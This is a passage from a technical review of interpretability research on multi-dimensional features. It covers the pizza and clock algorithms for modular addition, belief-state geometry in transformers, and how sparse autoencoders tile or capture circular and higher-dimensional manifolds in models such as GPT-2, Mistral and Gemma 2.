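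In the pizza algorithm, the signal weakens as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves closer to the centre. The sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 6 + 3 all equal 2 modulo 7, but their midpoints are 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint, the centre. The clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness, because it produces a point at distance 1 for every pair.

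Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much of the variation in the right answer's score remained among pairs with the same value of a − b. A low value indicates the pizza algorithm, and they found 0.17 for constant attention and 0.85 for standard attention. They also compared the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. In the pizza algorithm these effects are the same, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. The average cosine similarity between the effects was 99% with constant attention and 33% with standard attention.

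In another test, they kept only one circle in the embeddings of the network with constant attention. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got only 33% of sums right and failed completely at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91% right, because each circle helped at values of a − b where the others were weak.

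A plot of the embeddings shows where each number lies, but it would not have distinguished the two networks, because the later layers determine whether a network multiplies coordinates or averages points. Finding a ring in a larger model therefore does not establish how the model uses it.

### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined the input to the ReLU neurons in two of the models that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping the neurons by frequency and applying PCA to each group. A clock should give a ring at this point, since every sum lands at distance 1 from the centre, while a pizza should give a filled disc. Both models gave a disc, and its two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance.

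They also proved that the disc follows if each neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same phase. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two phases were nearly always close to equal, with almost no difference between standard and constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The two kinds of network still differ, but the gap between 99% and 33% may not mean that they use different algorithms.

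The disc was not universal either. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, each frequency gave a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions:

(cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β)

Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth flattens the torus into the disc.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes more abstractly what these networks have in common. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10.

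They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. By their formula, when the modulus P is 113, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads by at least a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of one million, 13 are enough, so a few circles can replace a very large number of separate directions.

### How general the circles are

Not every network that learns modular addition uses circles. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not settle how these worked. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of the task. It contrasts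 the plane that two-layer ReLU networks use with a theory that predicts P − 1 dimensions for P possible answers.

Circles can also go unnoticed if researchers arrange the points in the wrong order. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this was an artefact of analysing multiplication with tools made for addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. In that order, multiplication becomes addition of exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the network's embeddings again used only a few frequencies.

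*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that an image-generating model trained to add numbers shown as pictures also encodes them as periodic features and combines them using the addition identities. These findings don't explain why training finds circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to discover a circle just because a circle can represent the task, and traces the preferred frequencies to statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks throughout training.

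### Beliefs in a triangle

Modular addition has one right answer, but most text can't be predicted with certainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied how a network represents that uncertainty by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either stays in the same state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities.

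Someone who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state. The best they can do is assign a probability to each state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state. When a token x arrives, the belief state η changes to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the model, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. Dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

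The main experiment used the Mess3 model, which has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. Before any token, the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an A, it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After A then B, it is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), but after B then A, it is (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

The three probabilities add up to 1, so any two determine the third, and all possible belief states fit in a flat triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents all three being equally likely. Each token moves every point in the triangle into a smaller triangle near one corner. The next token does the same to the result, so longer sequences produce copies within copies, and the belief states form a fractal.

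As with the circle, one coordinate is not enough to compute the update. After A and C, the belief state is (0.36, 0.05, 0.59), with the same first probability as after A and B. But if the next token is B, the first probability falls to 0.18 after A and C, and to 0.05 after A and B.

The transformer never saw the hidden states and learned only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state b for every input and looked for a linear map from the 64-dimensional activation a,

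b ≈ Wa + c

with a matrix W and a vector c fitted by least squares. Mapped in this way, the activations from the last layer reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, a typical error of roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was similar when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was therefore not something that a linear map could have found in any set of activations.

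In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities form a smaller copy of the same triangle. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of the first state, and the same holds for the other tokens and their states. A network that predicts the next token well therefore has to carry this information whether or not it keeps track of hidden states.

Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer who knows where each group of three begins gives both the first and second bits a 50% chance of being 1, although seeing the first bit changes their belief state. If the network represented only next-token predictions, it would not need to distinguish the belief states before and after the first bit. But distances between its representations matched distances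 between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

This match appeared only when the researchers joined the activations from all layers into one vector. No single layer contained the full geometry, so an SAE trained on one layer could not have recovered it. The linear form is also an empirical finding. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task without representing the belief states linearly.

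They did not test whether the network uses its belief states to make predictions, so their evidence is weaker in this respect than the evidence from Nanda and colleagues' interventions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers a partial mechanism, interpreting attention as a step that moves information within the triangle to build up the belief state.

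*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on a more complex source, two processes that influence each other, and recovered a separate belief state for each with an R² of at least 0.992. If each process has three states, two separate beliefs take four dimensions in total, while a single belief over the nine joint states takes eight.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that had not been trained for the task. When its prompt contained only a sequence from a hidden Markov model, the model developed activations from which linear probes could read the belief states. For every process except Mess3, the belief states could be recovered more accurately from the activations than from the true next-token probabilities.

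*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. Researchers steered one model through eight hidden states arranged in a ring as it generated text, then trained a second model on that text. A linear map recovered the belief states from the second model. But R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model trained on text in which the eight states appeared just as often. The paper attributes this difference to learning how one state leads to the next, so most of the fit may come from recognising the current state.

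### From small networks to language models

The modular-addition networks show that training can produce features of two or more dimensions and that a network can depend on them. They give little evidence of how many such features a language model has, because their task is itself circular and they have almost nothing else to store. Nanda and colleagues' network needs ten dimensions for its five circles and has 128 available, so it does not need superposition.

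Belief states raise a similar problem of scale. Representing them for a source with n hidden states takes up to n − 1 dimensions, and Shai and colleagues expect that natural language would require more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model would then have to compress its belief states, and their theory does not yet predict which parts of the geometry the compression would preserve.

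Work on pretrained models also suggests that the algorithms may not carry over. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that language models add numbers with a version of the clock algorithm. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle but does not use that circle to add modulo 12.

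## How a sparse autoencoder encodes a circle

Researchers can choose a circular task for a small network, but in a language model they first have to find the circles. One way is to search the latents of an SAE. The results depend on how the SAE divides a circle among atoms that each cover only one direction.

The hand calculations below are for a perfect circle and assume an idealised encoder that gives every latent its best value for each point. A real encoder is one linear map followed by a threshold, so trained SAEs can do worse.

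### Why two atoms are not enough

Latent values can't be negative, so two atoms along the axes can rebuild only the quarter of the circle between them. If negative values were allowed, the same two atoms could rebuild the whole circle. For a circle of radius 1, the latent values at angle θ would be cos θ and sin θ.

Three atoms, 120 degrees apart, are enough because every point then lies between two of them. Four atoms, pointing both ways along each axis, are easier for a real encoder because applying a ReLU to cos θ, −cos θ, sin θ and −sin θ gives exactly the right activations. At 200 degrees, for example, the left-pointing atom has an activation of 0.94, the downward one has 0.34 and the other two have zero.

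The decoder's bias could replace the third atom. With a bias of (−1, −1), two atoms can rebuild every point on the circle, using activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. But the SAE adds its bias on every input, so when the circular feature is absent, both latents would have to be active to cancel the bias.

### What more atoms save

Suppose N atoms of length 1 are evenly spaced around the circle, and let h = π/N be half the angle between neighbours. A point at angle φ past one atom, on the way to the next, is exactly

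sin(2h − φ)/sin(2h) times the first atom plus sin(φ)/sin(2h) times the next.

An L1 penalty counts the sum of these two values, which simplifies to

cos(φ − h)/cos h

The sum is 1 at an atom and largest halfway between two atoms. Its average over the circle is

tan(h)/h = tan(π/N)/(π/N)

No set of unit atoms can bring the sum below 1, because steps with a total length of less than 1 can't reach a point at distance 1. With few atoms, most points require steps in two quite different directions, which raises the sum above 1. The excess shrinks as atoms are added, and for large N it averages only about 3.3/N².

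If only one latent may be active, the nearest atom does best with the value cos φ, where φ is now the angle to that atom. This leaves a squared error of sin² φ, which averages

1/2 − sin(2h)/(4h)

| Atoms | Average L1 with two active latents and no error | Mean squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

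The incentive to add atoms depends on the type of SAE. In an L1 SAE, every extra atom lowers the loss a little. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the lowest possible loss is about 0.122 with four evenly spaced atoms and can't fall below 0.0975 with any number of atoms, so tiling the circle with more than four lowers the loss by at most about a fifth.

A TopK SAE has no incentive to use more than three atoms for the circle if two of its k active latents are available, because three atoms already give zero error. If only one is available, every extra atom reduces the error. A JumpReLU SAE's loss includes a penalty for each active latent. If that penalty is 0.1, using one latent instead of two lowers the total loss once there are at least six atoms, because the error with six is 0.087, which is less than the penalty saved.

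Adding atoms stops lowering the L1 sooner if the feature takes only a few exact values. For the weekday heptagon, seven atoms already bring the L1 down to 1 with no error, so an eighth would improve neither.

### SAEs trained on a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. They show results for 4, 8 and 24 latents. The atoms spread out around the circle, and each latent was active on its own arc. With more latents, each one was active less often and the total loss fell slightly, levelling off only after dozens of latents.

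Their penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its atom, which has the same effect as using atoms of length 1. The calculation therefore predicts the small improvement, although real encoders can't match the ideal values exactly. For example, with eight atoms, a point halfway between two neighbours should give each of their latents a value of 0.54, but a ReLU latent that reaches 1 at its own atom and 0 at the next gives 0.74.

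As with the seven weekday latents, a list of narrow latents like these doesn't show whether they together represent a circle. Sparsity can also split up ordinary one-dimensional features. If two perpendicular features are both active with value 1, two separate atoms give an L1 of 2, while one atom along the diagonal gives 1.41 and uses only one latent. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a pair of latents, that L1 and TopK sparsity favour mixed latents when reconstruction is equally good. The results are called feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one, and feature absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over some of a broad latent's cases.

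### Dividing latents among many features

Tiling is a bigger problem if it uses up latents that could have represented other features. Michaud and colleagues study this by adapting a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), in which a neural network divides its capacity among many data manifolds.

They assume that each latent is active for only one feature, that its atom lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Feature absorption breaks the first of these assumptions, as they acknowledge. If all three hold, the losses for different features simply add up:

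loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on the feature when it is active. Training an SAE with N latents amounts to finding the values of nᵢ that add up to N and give the lowest loss.

If every feature is either present or absent, it has a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one, and further latents don't help. The best choice is to give one latent to each of the N most common features. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with a feature's rank as a power law:

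pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

The features left without a latent then add a loss proportional to N^−α. A wider SAE simply finds more features.

Now suppose that every feature is a manifold, and that its loss falls gradually as n^−β. One more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about

β pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β)

In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Solving for nᵢ gives

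nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

When β is greater than α, γ is below 1. The number of latents per feature then falls so slowly with rank that the common features' share of all latents shrinks as the SAE grows. The number of discovered features (those with at least one latent) grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^−α.

When β is less than α, γ is above 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the SAE becomes. The rarest discovered feature has about one latent, so its rank i satisfies N i^−γ ≈ 1, up to a constant. The number of discovered features therefore grows only as

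N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The loss still falls steadily, as N^−β, but mostly because the SAE covers common manifolds more finely. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological.

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 1, a large SAE discovers about one feature for every four latents. With the same α and β = 0.05, the formulas give roughly 7,500 features for a million latents and 38,000 for ten million, and the most common feature alone takes up about a third of the latents.

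A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues calculated the best allocation of latents when only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE discovered about 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

A circle could not do this, because its loss levels off above zero and the part that tiling can remove shrinks as 1/N². By this calculation, if a circle replaced the manifold in the simulation, with λ = 0.1, it would get only about 9,000 of the 100 million latents.

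Higher-dimensional surfaces are a greater concern because the loss falls more slowly as latents are added. In Brill's model, the loss on a manifold of dimension d falls as n^(−c/d), where c is a constant. Halving the distance between neighbouring atoms takes twice as many atoms on a circle, but about 128 times as many on a seven-dimensional surface. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, the loss on the higher-dimensional ones kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, they measured a β of roughly 0.05.

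### When the feature also varies in strength

The points on a circle or hollow sphere all lie at the same distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on points at distances between 0.5 and 2, as if the feature varied in strength. These SAEs did not tile the shape. Their loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, which probably means the SAEs had learned one atom in each direction along each axis. The loss of JumpReLU SAEs levelled off in the same way.

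The idealised calculation doesn't predict this result. It gives the same proportional saving at every distance from the centre, so extra atoms should still help.

A likely explanation is that a real encoder can't produce the right latent values at every distance. To keep a latent inactive outside a short arc, the encoder needs a threshold, and a threshold that works at one distance fails at another. Suppose the thresholds of eight latents are set so that, at distance 1, each latent is active within 45 degrees of its atom. At distance 0.5, none of them is active. At distance 2, each is active within 69 degrees, so their arcs overlap much more.

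Without thresholds, each latent is active on half of the circle at any distance from the origin. Any even number of evenly spaced atoms, from four up, can then reconstruct every point exactly, and the average L1 is 4/π (about 1.27) times the distance regardless of the number of atoms. Four atoms are therefore as good as any larger number, which fits the plateau at two latents per dimension.

Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and say this result is probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling. It agrees with the intensity direction that Engels and colleagues found in groups of SAE latents from language models. However, the strongest points in the toy data were four times as far from the centre as the weakest. If a real feature's strength varies much less, a threshold could work across its whole range, and tiling might still be worthwhile. Michaud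 and colleagues add that a low-dimensional manifold could curve through many dimensions of the surrounding space, which might lead to different solutions.

### Whether real SAEs scale badly

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies, which determine α, or the shapes of real feature manifolds, which determine β. Measuring the loss curve of a real SAE wouldn't answer it either. In their model, the smaller of the two exponents determines how fast the loss falls, so either regime could produce the same curve.

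For a rough estimate of α, they measured how often latents are active in two of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a published set for Google's Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They conclude that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent represented one feature. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would put α between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α is below any positive β, which would put the SAEs in the better regime, at least over this range of ranks. Tiling and absorption could also distort the frequencies.

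They also estimate α from the scaling laws of language models themselves and get a value between 0.07 and 0.34, though they call this second estimate highly speculative. If α is in that range, a feature shaped like a hollow sphere of dimension 6 to 8, with β around 0.05, would be enough for pathological scaling.

Later work supports the idea that geometry affects how fast an SAE improves with width. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all layers of two Gemma 2 models. In the larger model, the curvature of the activations at each layer accounted for 93% of the variation in the width exponent between layers. Geometry also predicted the exponents of held-out layers better than depth did.

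Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic surfaces where the two varied independently. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as SAE width increased, while curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error remaining at the largest width. The SAEs rebuilt flat surfaces almost perfectly.

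A circle is curved but lies in a plane, so two active atoms can rebuild it exactly. The remaining error Zaher and colleagues describe arises when a surface bends out of the flat space the active atoms span.

Their results fit the assumption that a manifold's shape determines β, but don't show which regime real SAEs are in. They measured the geometry of whole layers rather than single features, and they measured reconstruction error without counting the features an SAE had discovered.

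*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers evidence for the better regime. It reports on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. But two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If a small SAE had eight evenly spaced atoms on a circle and a larger one had sixteen, all eight would have a match, so tiling could pass this test.

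Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with widespread tiling. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. If the extra latents had mostly gone into finer tiling, broad latents should have become rarer. But the larger SAEs were also allowed more active latents per input, which reduces the pressure to split broad latents. In one example, a broad latent for words beginning with "a" split in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. It did not split when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest. Similarly, in the circle calculation, a TopK SAE gains nothing from tiling once two active latents are available.

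### Looking for crowded atoms

If many latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, their atoms should point in nearly the same directions. Michaud and colleagues therefore measured the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high.

Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined one of these SAEs, which had 262,000 latents, and found that the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead, meaning that it never activated in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the active latents responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold with these pairs during training, before the sparsity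 penalty eliminated one latent from each.

They found more crowding among the SAE latents for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, where a meaningful fraction of latents had a very close neighbour. But they trained these SAEs with an L1 penalty, which does little to discourage duplicate latents, so the close neighbours may be copies.

Finding no very close neighbours rules out only dense tiling. The similarity between neighbouring atoms evenly spaced on a circle exceeds 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them. Seven evenly spaced latents for the days of the week would have a similarity of only 0.62 to their neighbours, so this test would not detect them.

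Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the directions of atoms do not reliably show which atoms share a manifold. For instance, the four atoms along the axes of a plane are perpendicular or opposite to each other, even though they help encode the same circle.

They also trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and varied the number of active latents per input. With about four, the SAEs came closest to subspace capture, in which a small fixed group of latents represents the whole shape. With fewer, the SAEs split the shapes into separate pieces. With many more, they showed dilution, in which redundant latents overlap and no compact group can replace them. A TopK SAE isn't penalized for using all the latents it is allowed, so a high limit removes the need to split shapes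 into pieces but doesn't encourage a compact solution. In SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found mainly dilution.

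## Finding multi-dimensional features in language models from sparse autoencoder latents

An SAE that tiles a circle has many atoms pointing in similar directions. Engels and colleagues used this to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multi-dimensional features. They grouped an SAE's atoms by direction, without starting from a concept such as weekdays, and then looked at the shape each group produced.

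### Grouping atoms by direction

In its simplest form, the method links two atoms if their cosine similarity is at or above a threshold, and treats each connected set of atoms as a cluster. Atoms on opposite sides of a ring can be in the same cluster because a chain of close neighbours connects them. With a threshold of 0.5, a chain around an evenly spaced ring needs at least six atoms.

Engels and colleagues expect SAEs to learn such chains. If an SAE had only two atoms for an irreducible two-dimensional feature, both would have to be active on nearly every input with that feature, and the sparsity penalty discourages this. But a TopK SAE may learn only four atoms, which point along the positive and negative axes and have cosine similarities of 0 or −1. The method would then put each atom in its own cluster and fail to find the circle. It is therefore suited to features that the SAE has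 represented with a chain of atoms.

They also argue that different clusters span nearly perpendicular subspaces, since atoms in different clusters have low similarity. This holds if the threshold is very small, but not at 0.5, the value they used for Mistral. Suppose two planes meet at right angles along a line, and each contains three atoms at 60, 90 and 120 degrees from that line. No atom in one plane has a similarity above 0.25 to any atom in the other, even though both planes contain the line.

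After clustering the latents, Engels and colleagues ran the SAE on a large sample of activations and reconstructed each activation using only the latents in one cluster. They ignored tokens on which none of these latents was active. They then applied PCA to the reconstructions and looked for irreducible shapes, either by eye or with the separability and mixture indices. Leaving out the other latents removes most of the unrelated information about the text, which would otherwise dominate the PCA projections. But the projections also omit any part of the feature that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

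The researchers first tried the method on ten-dimensional toy data in which every point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. In an SAE with 64 latents, the atoms of the active latents lay almost exactly in one plane or the other, and clustering recovered both circles. This was an easy test because the researchers set the number of clusters to two and no point combined the two circles.

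### Rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used an existing SAE for layer 7 with about 25,000 latents. They divided its atoms into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which finds groups whose members are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to other groups. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye. Three stood out, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each arranged in order around a ring. Years don't repeat like days and months, so their ring doesn't correspond to a calendar cycle.

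They then measured both indices for each of the 1,000 clusters in up to four planes, formed by neighbouring pairs of the first five principal components, and averaged the results. They ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When they combined the two indices differently, the ranks were 8th, 105th and 12th.

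The researchers had already found the rings by eye, so these ranks show that known rings tend to score well on the indices, but not that a high score identifies a meaningful feature. Eight clusters scored higher than the days, and the months dropped 77 places when the formula changed. All the top clusters showed clear patterns by current token, so some may mainly reflect differences between individual words. Two of them, one for "such" and one for "B", also showed some grouping by the next token, which Engels and colleagues see as possible support for belief states in language models.

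They trained their own SAEs for Mistral 7B, with 65,536 latents each, and searched the one for layer 8. Spectral clustering was difficult at this size, so they linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, and they inspected roughly 2,000 of them. They found rings for days and months again, but no other shape that was both interesting and clearly irreducible.

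The rings in Mistral also contained intermediate values, such as tokens for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range of similarity thresholds, though too low a threshold merged all atoms into one cluster and too high a threshold left every atom on its own.

### What the search can miss

Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable cases. They may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, the clustering may be too weak, most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or there may be few of them.

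Their method can't easily tell these explanations apart, because it relies on two-dimensional projections of shapes. A hollow sphere in three dimensions is irreducible, but if points cover it evenly, its projection onto any plane has a separability index of only 0.79 bits, compared with 1.95 for the weekday heptagon. A hollow sphere in four dimensions projects to an evenly filled disc with an index of 0.21 bits. In their synthetic tests, Engels and colleagues took values below 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature was probably separable. Inspection by eye has a similar bias, since a researcher will recognise a ring in plots of unfamiliar clusters more readily than a projection of a curved surface.

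One possible improvement is to group atoms by shared subspace instead of similarity. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with k-subspace clustering, which sorts atoms into groups that each fit a low-dimensional subspace, so perpendicular atoms can belong to the same group. The search uses 512 or 768 groups and keeps those with an estimated rank of at least three, so it would discard a flat ring centred at zero but could keep a cone.

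### Calendar latents in SAEs of different sizes

Researchers who followed up on the weekday ring compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. The smallest had a single weekday latent, which responded strongly to all seven days. The largest had 128 times as many latents in total but only ten weekday latents, seven for single days and three that responded to every day.

This fits the earlier calculation for a heptagon, where adding an eighth atom gave no improvement. The three latents for all days could represent the component the days share. If the SAE had been tiling a continuous circle, it would probably have more latents that each covered part of a day or the boundary between two days.

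Years split less neatly into separate latents, and only the largest SAEs had more than a few latents for single years. Most year latents covered a range of years or a pattern such as the start and end of decades. The first two principal components of the atoms for single years separated only a few years of the 21st century. When the researchers included latents that each covered several years, the atoms lay in chronological order around the centre of the plot.

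In this plane, the angle followed the date, while the distance from the centre seemed to reflect how specific a latent was to a particular time. The researchers then projected the atoms of other latents onto the plane. The projections were close to the centre, but their angles still roughly followed chronological order. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before latents for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and a latent for Donald Trump came after them. But "medieval" and "fascism" had about the same angle. The researchers labelled only latents they could assign to a period, so the plot doesn't show how many others fell in places that made no sense.

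The researchers called this a timeline direction, although the years are ordered by angle. It did not match any single latent or any principal component of the SAE's full set of atoms, so someone who examined only those would have missed it. The researchers found it because they started from latents they already knew responded to years.

They also tried to find such groups automatically by reducing the atoms to a two-dimensional map and looking for dense regions. This recovered a cluster of single-year latents but not the weekday or month clusters that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2 with spectral clustering. Most of the other clusters had no clear interpretation. The number of shapes found therefore depends on the clustering method as well as the model.

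### When a few atoms can capture a manifold

Tiling makes a feature easier to find by similarity, but it also spreads the feature over many latents. Bhalla and colleagues define the alternative, subspace capture, more precisely. Suppose a manifold lies in a subspace with m dimensions. An SAE captures it with precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most m latents for which

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

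at every point x of the manifold. The sum runs over the latents in S, Dᵢ is the atom of latent i, and zᵢ(x) is its value.

Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture occurs. Some set of m atoms must span the manifold's subspace exactly, and the SAE must reconstruct every point of the manifold to within an error λ. The atoms must also be incoherent, which means that no two atoms in the whole dictionary have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value, where

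μ < 1/(2m − 1)

An idealised encoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. At each step, it picks the atom that best matches the part of the input it has not yet reconstructed. Incoherence ensures that it picks atoms from the right set, because atoms outside that set are too different to match a combination of those in it.

For a plane, m is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so any two atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For a three-dimensional subspace, the limit is 1/5, or 78.5 degrees. The guarantee also gets weaker as μ approaches the limit, because the bound on the error contains the factor 1/(1 − (2m − 1)μ), which is 10 for a plane if μ is 0.3.

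Trained SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. Engels and colleagues' SAE for Mistral had about 2,700 clusters linked by similarities of at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit for every m above 1. Even a carefully designed SAE could not meet the condition for a ring centred at zero. Unless it uses the bias, it needs at least three atoms in the plane, and any three include two whose similarity is at least 0.5 in absolute value. The theorem avoids this problem because the coefficients in its proof, unlike latent values, can be negative.

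Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the idealised encoder and a trained one. The theorem shows that atoms with one direction each can in principle capture a curved feature, but not that training produces such a solution. Training may instead produce tiling, which they call shattering if the sets of active latents hardly overlap from one region to the next, and dilution if they overlap heavily.

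### A test with 48 known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues built the 48 shapes for their synthetic test from eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each type and scaled them all to the same typical size so that large shapes would not dominate the loss. They placed each shape in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise.

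They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, with between 3 and 25 active latents per input. To measure how well an SAE captured a given shape, they took the inputs containing that shape and selected latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. They then decoded only the selected latents and compared the result with the shape's true contribution. An R² near 1 with about as many latents as the shape has dimensions would indicate capture.

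R² was highest when k, the number of active latents, was about 4. At lower k, the SAEs split each shape across latents that they also used for other shapes, and at higher k they showed dilution. Two other measurements support this division into three regimes: the number of latents active on at least a tenth of a shape's points, and how widely the points that activate one latent are spread over the shape.

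The peak at four active latents is surprising because the shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them together need about 10 dimensions, more than four latents can rebuild exactly. The SAEs at the peak therefore can't have achieved full capture, even though they were the best of those tested. The only tested value below 4 was 3, so the evidence for the low regime comes from a very narrow range.

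The data also contain little superposition. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, counting one for each line segment, and they sit in a 128-dimensional space. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as beginning when the total exceeds the dimension of the space. The random subspaces do overlap, but a language model presumably has far more features per dimension. The test shows that k affects how an SAE divides up a shape, but the best k for a language model could be quite different.

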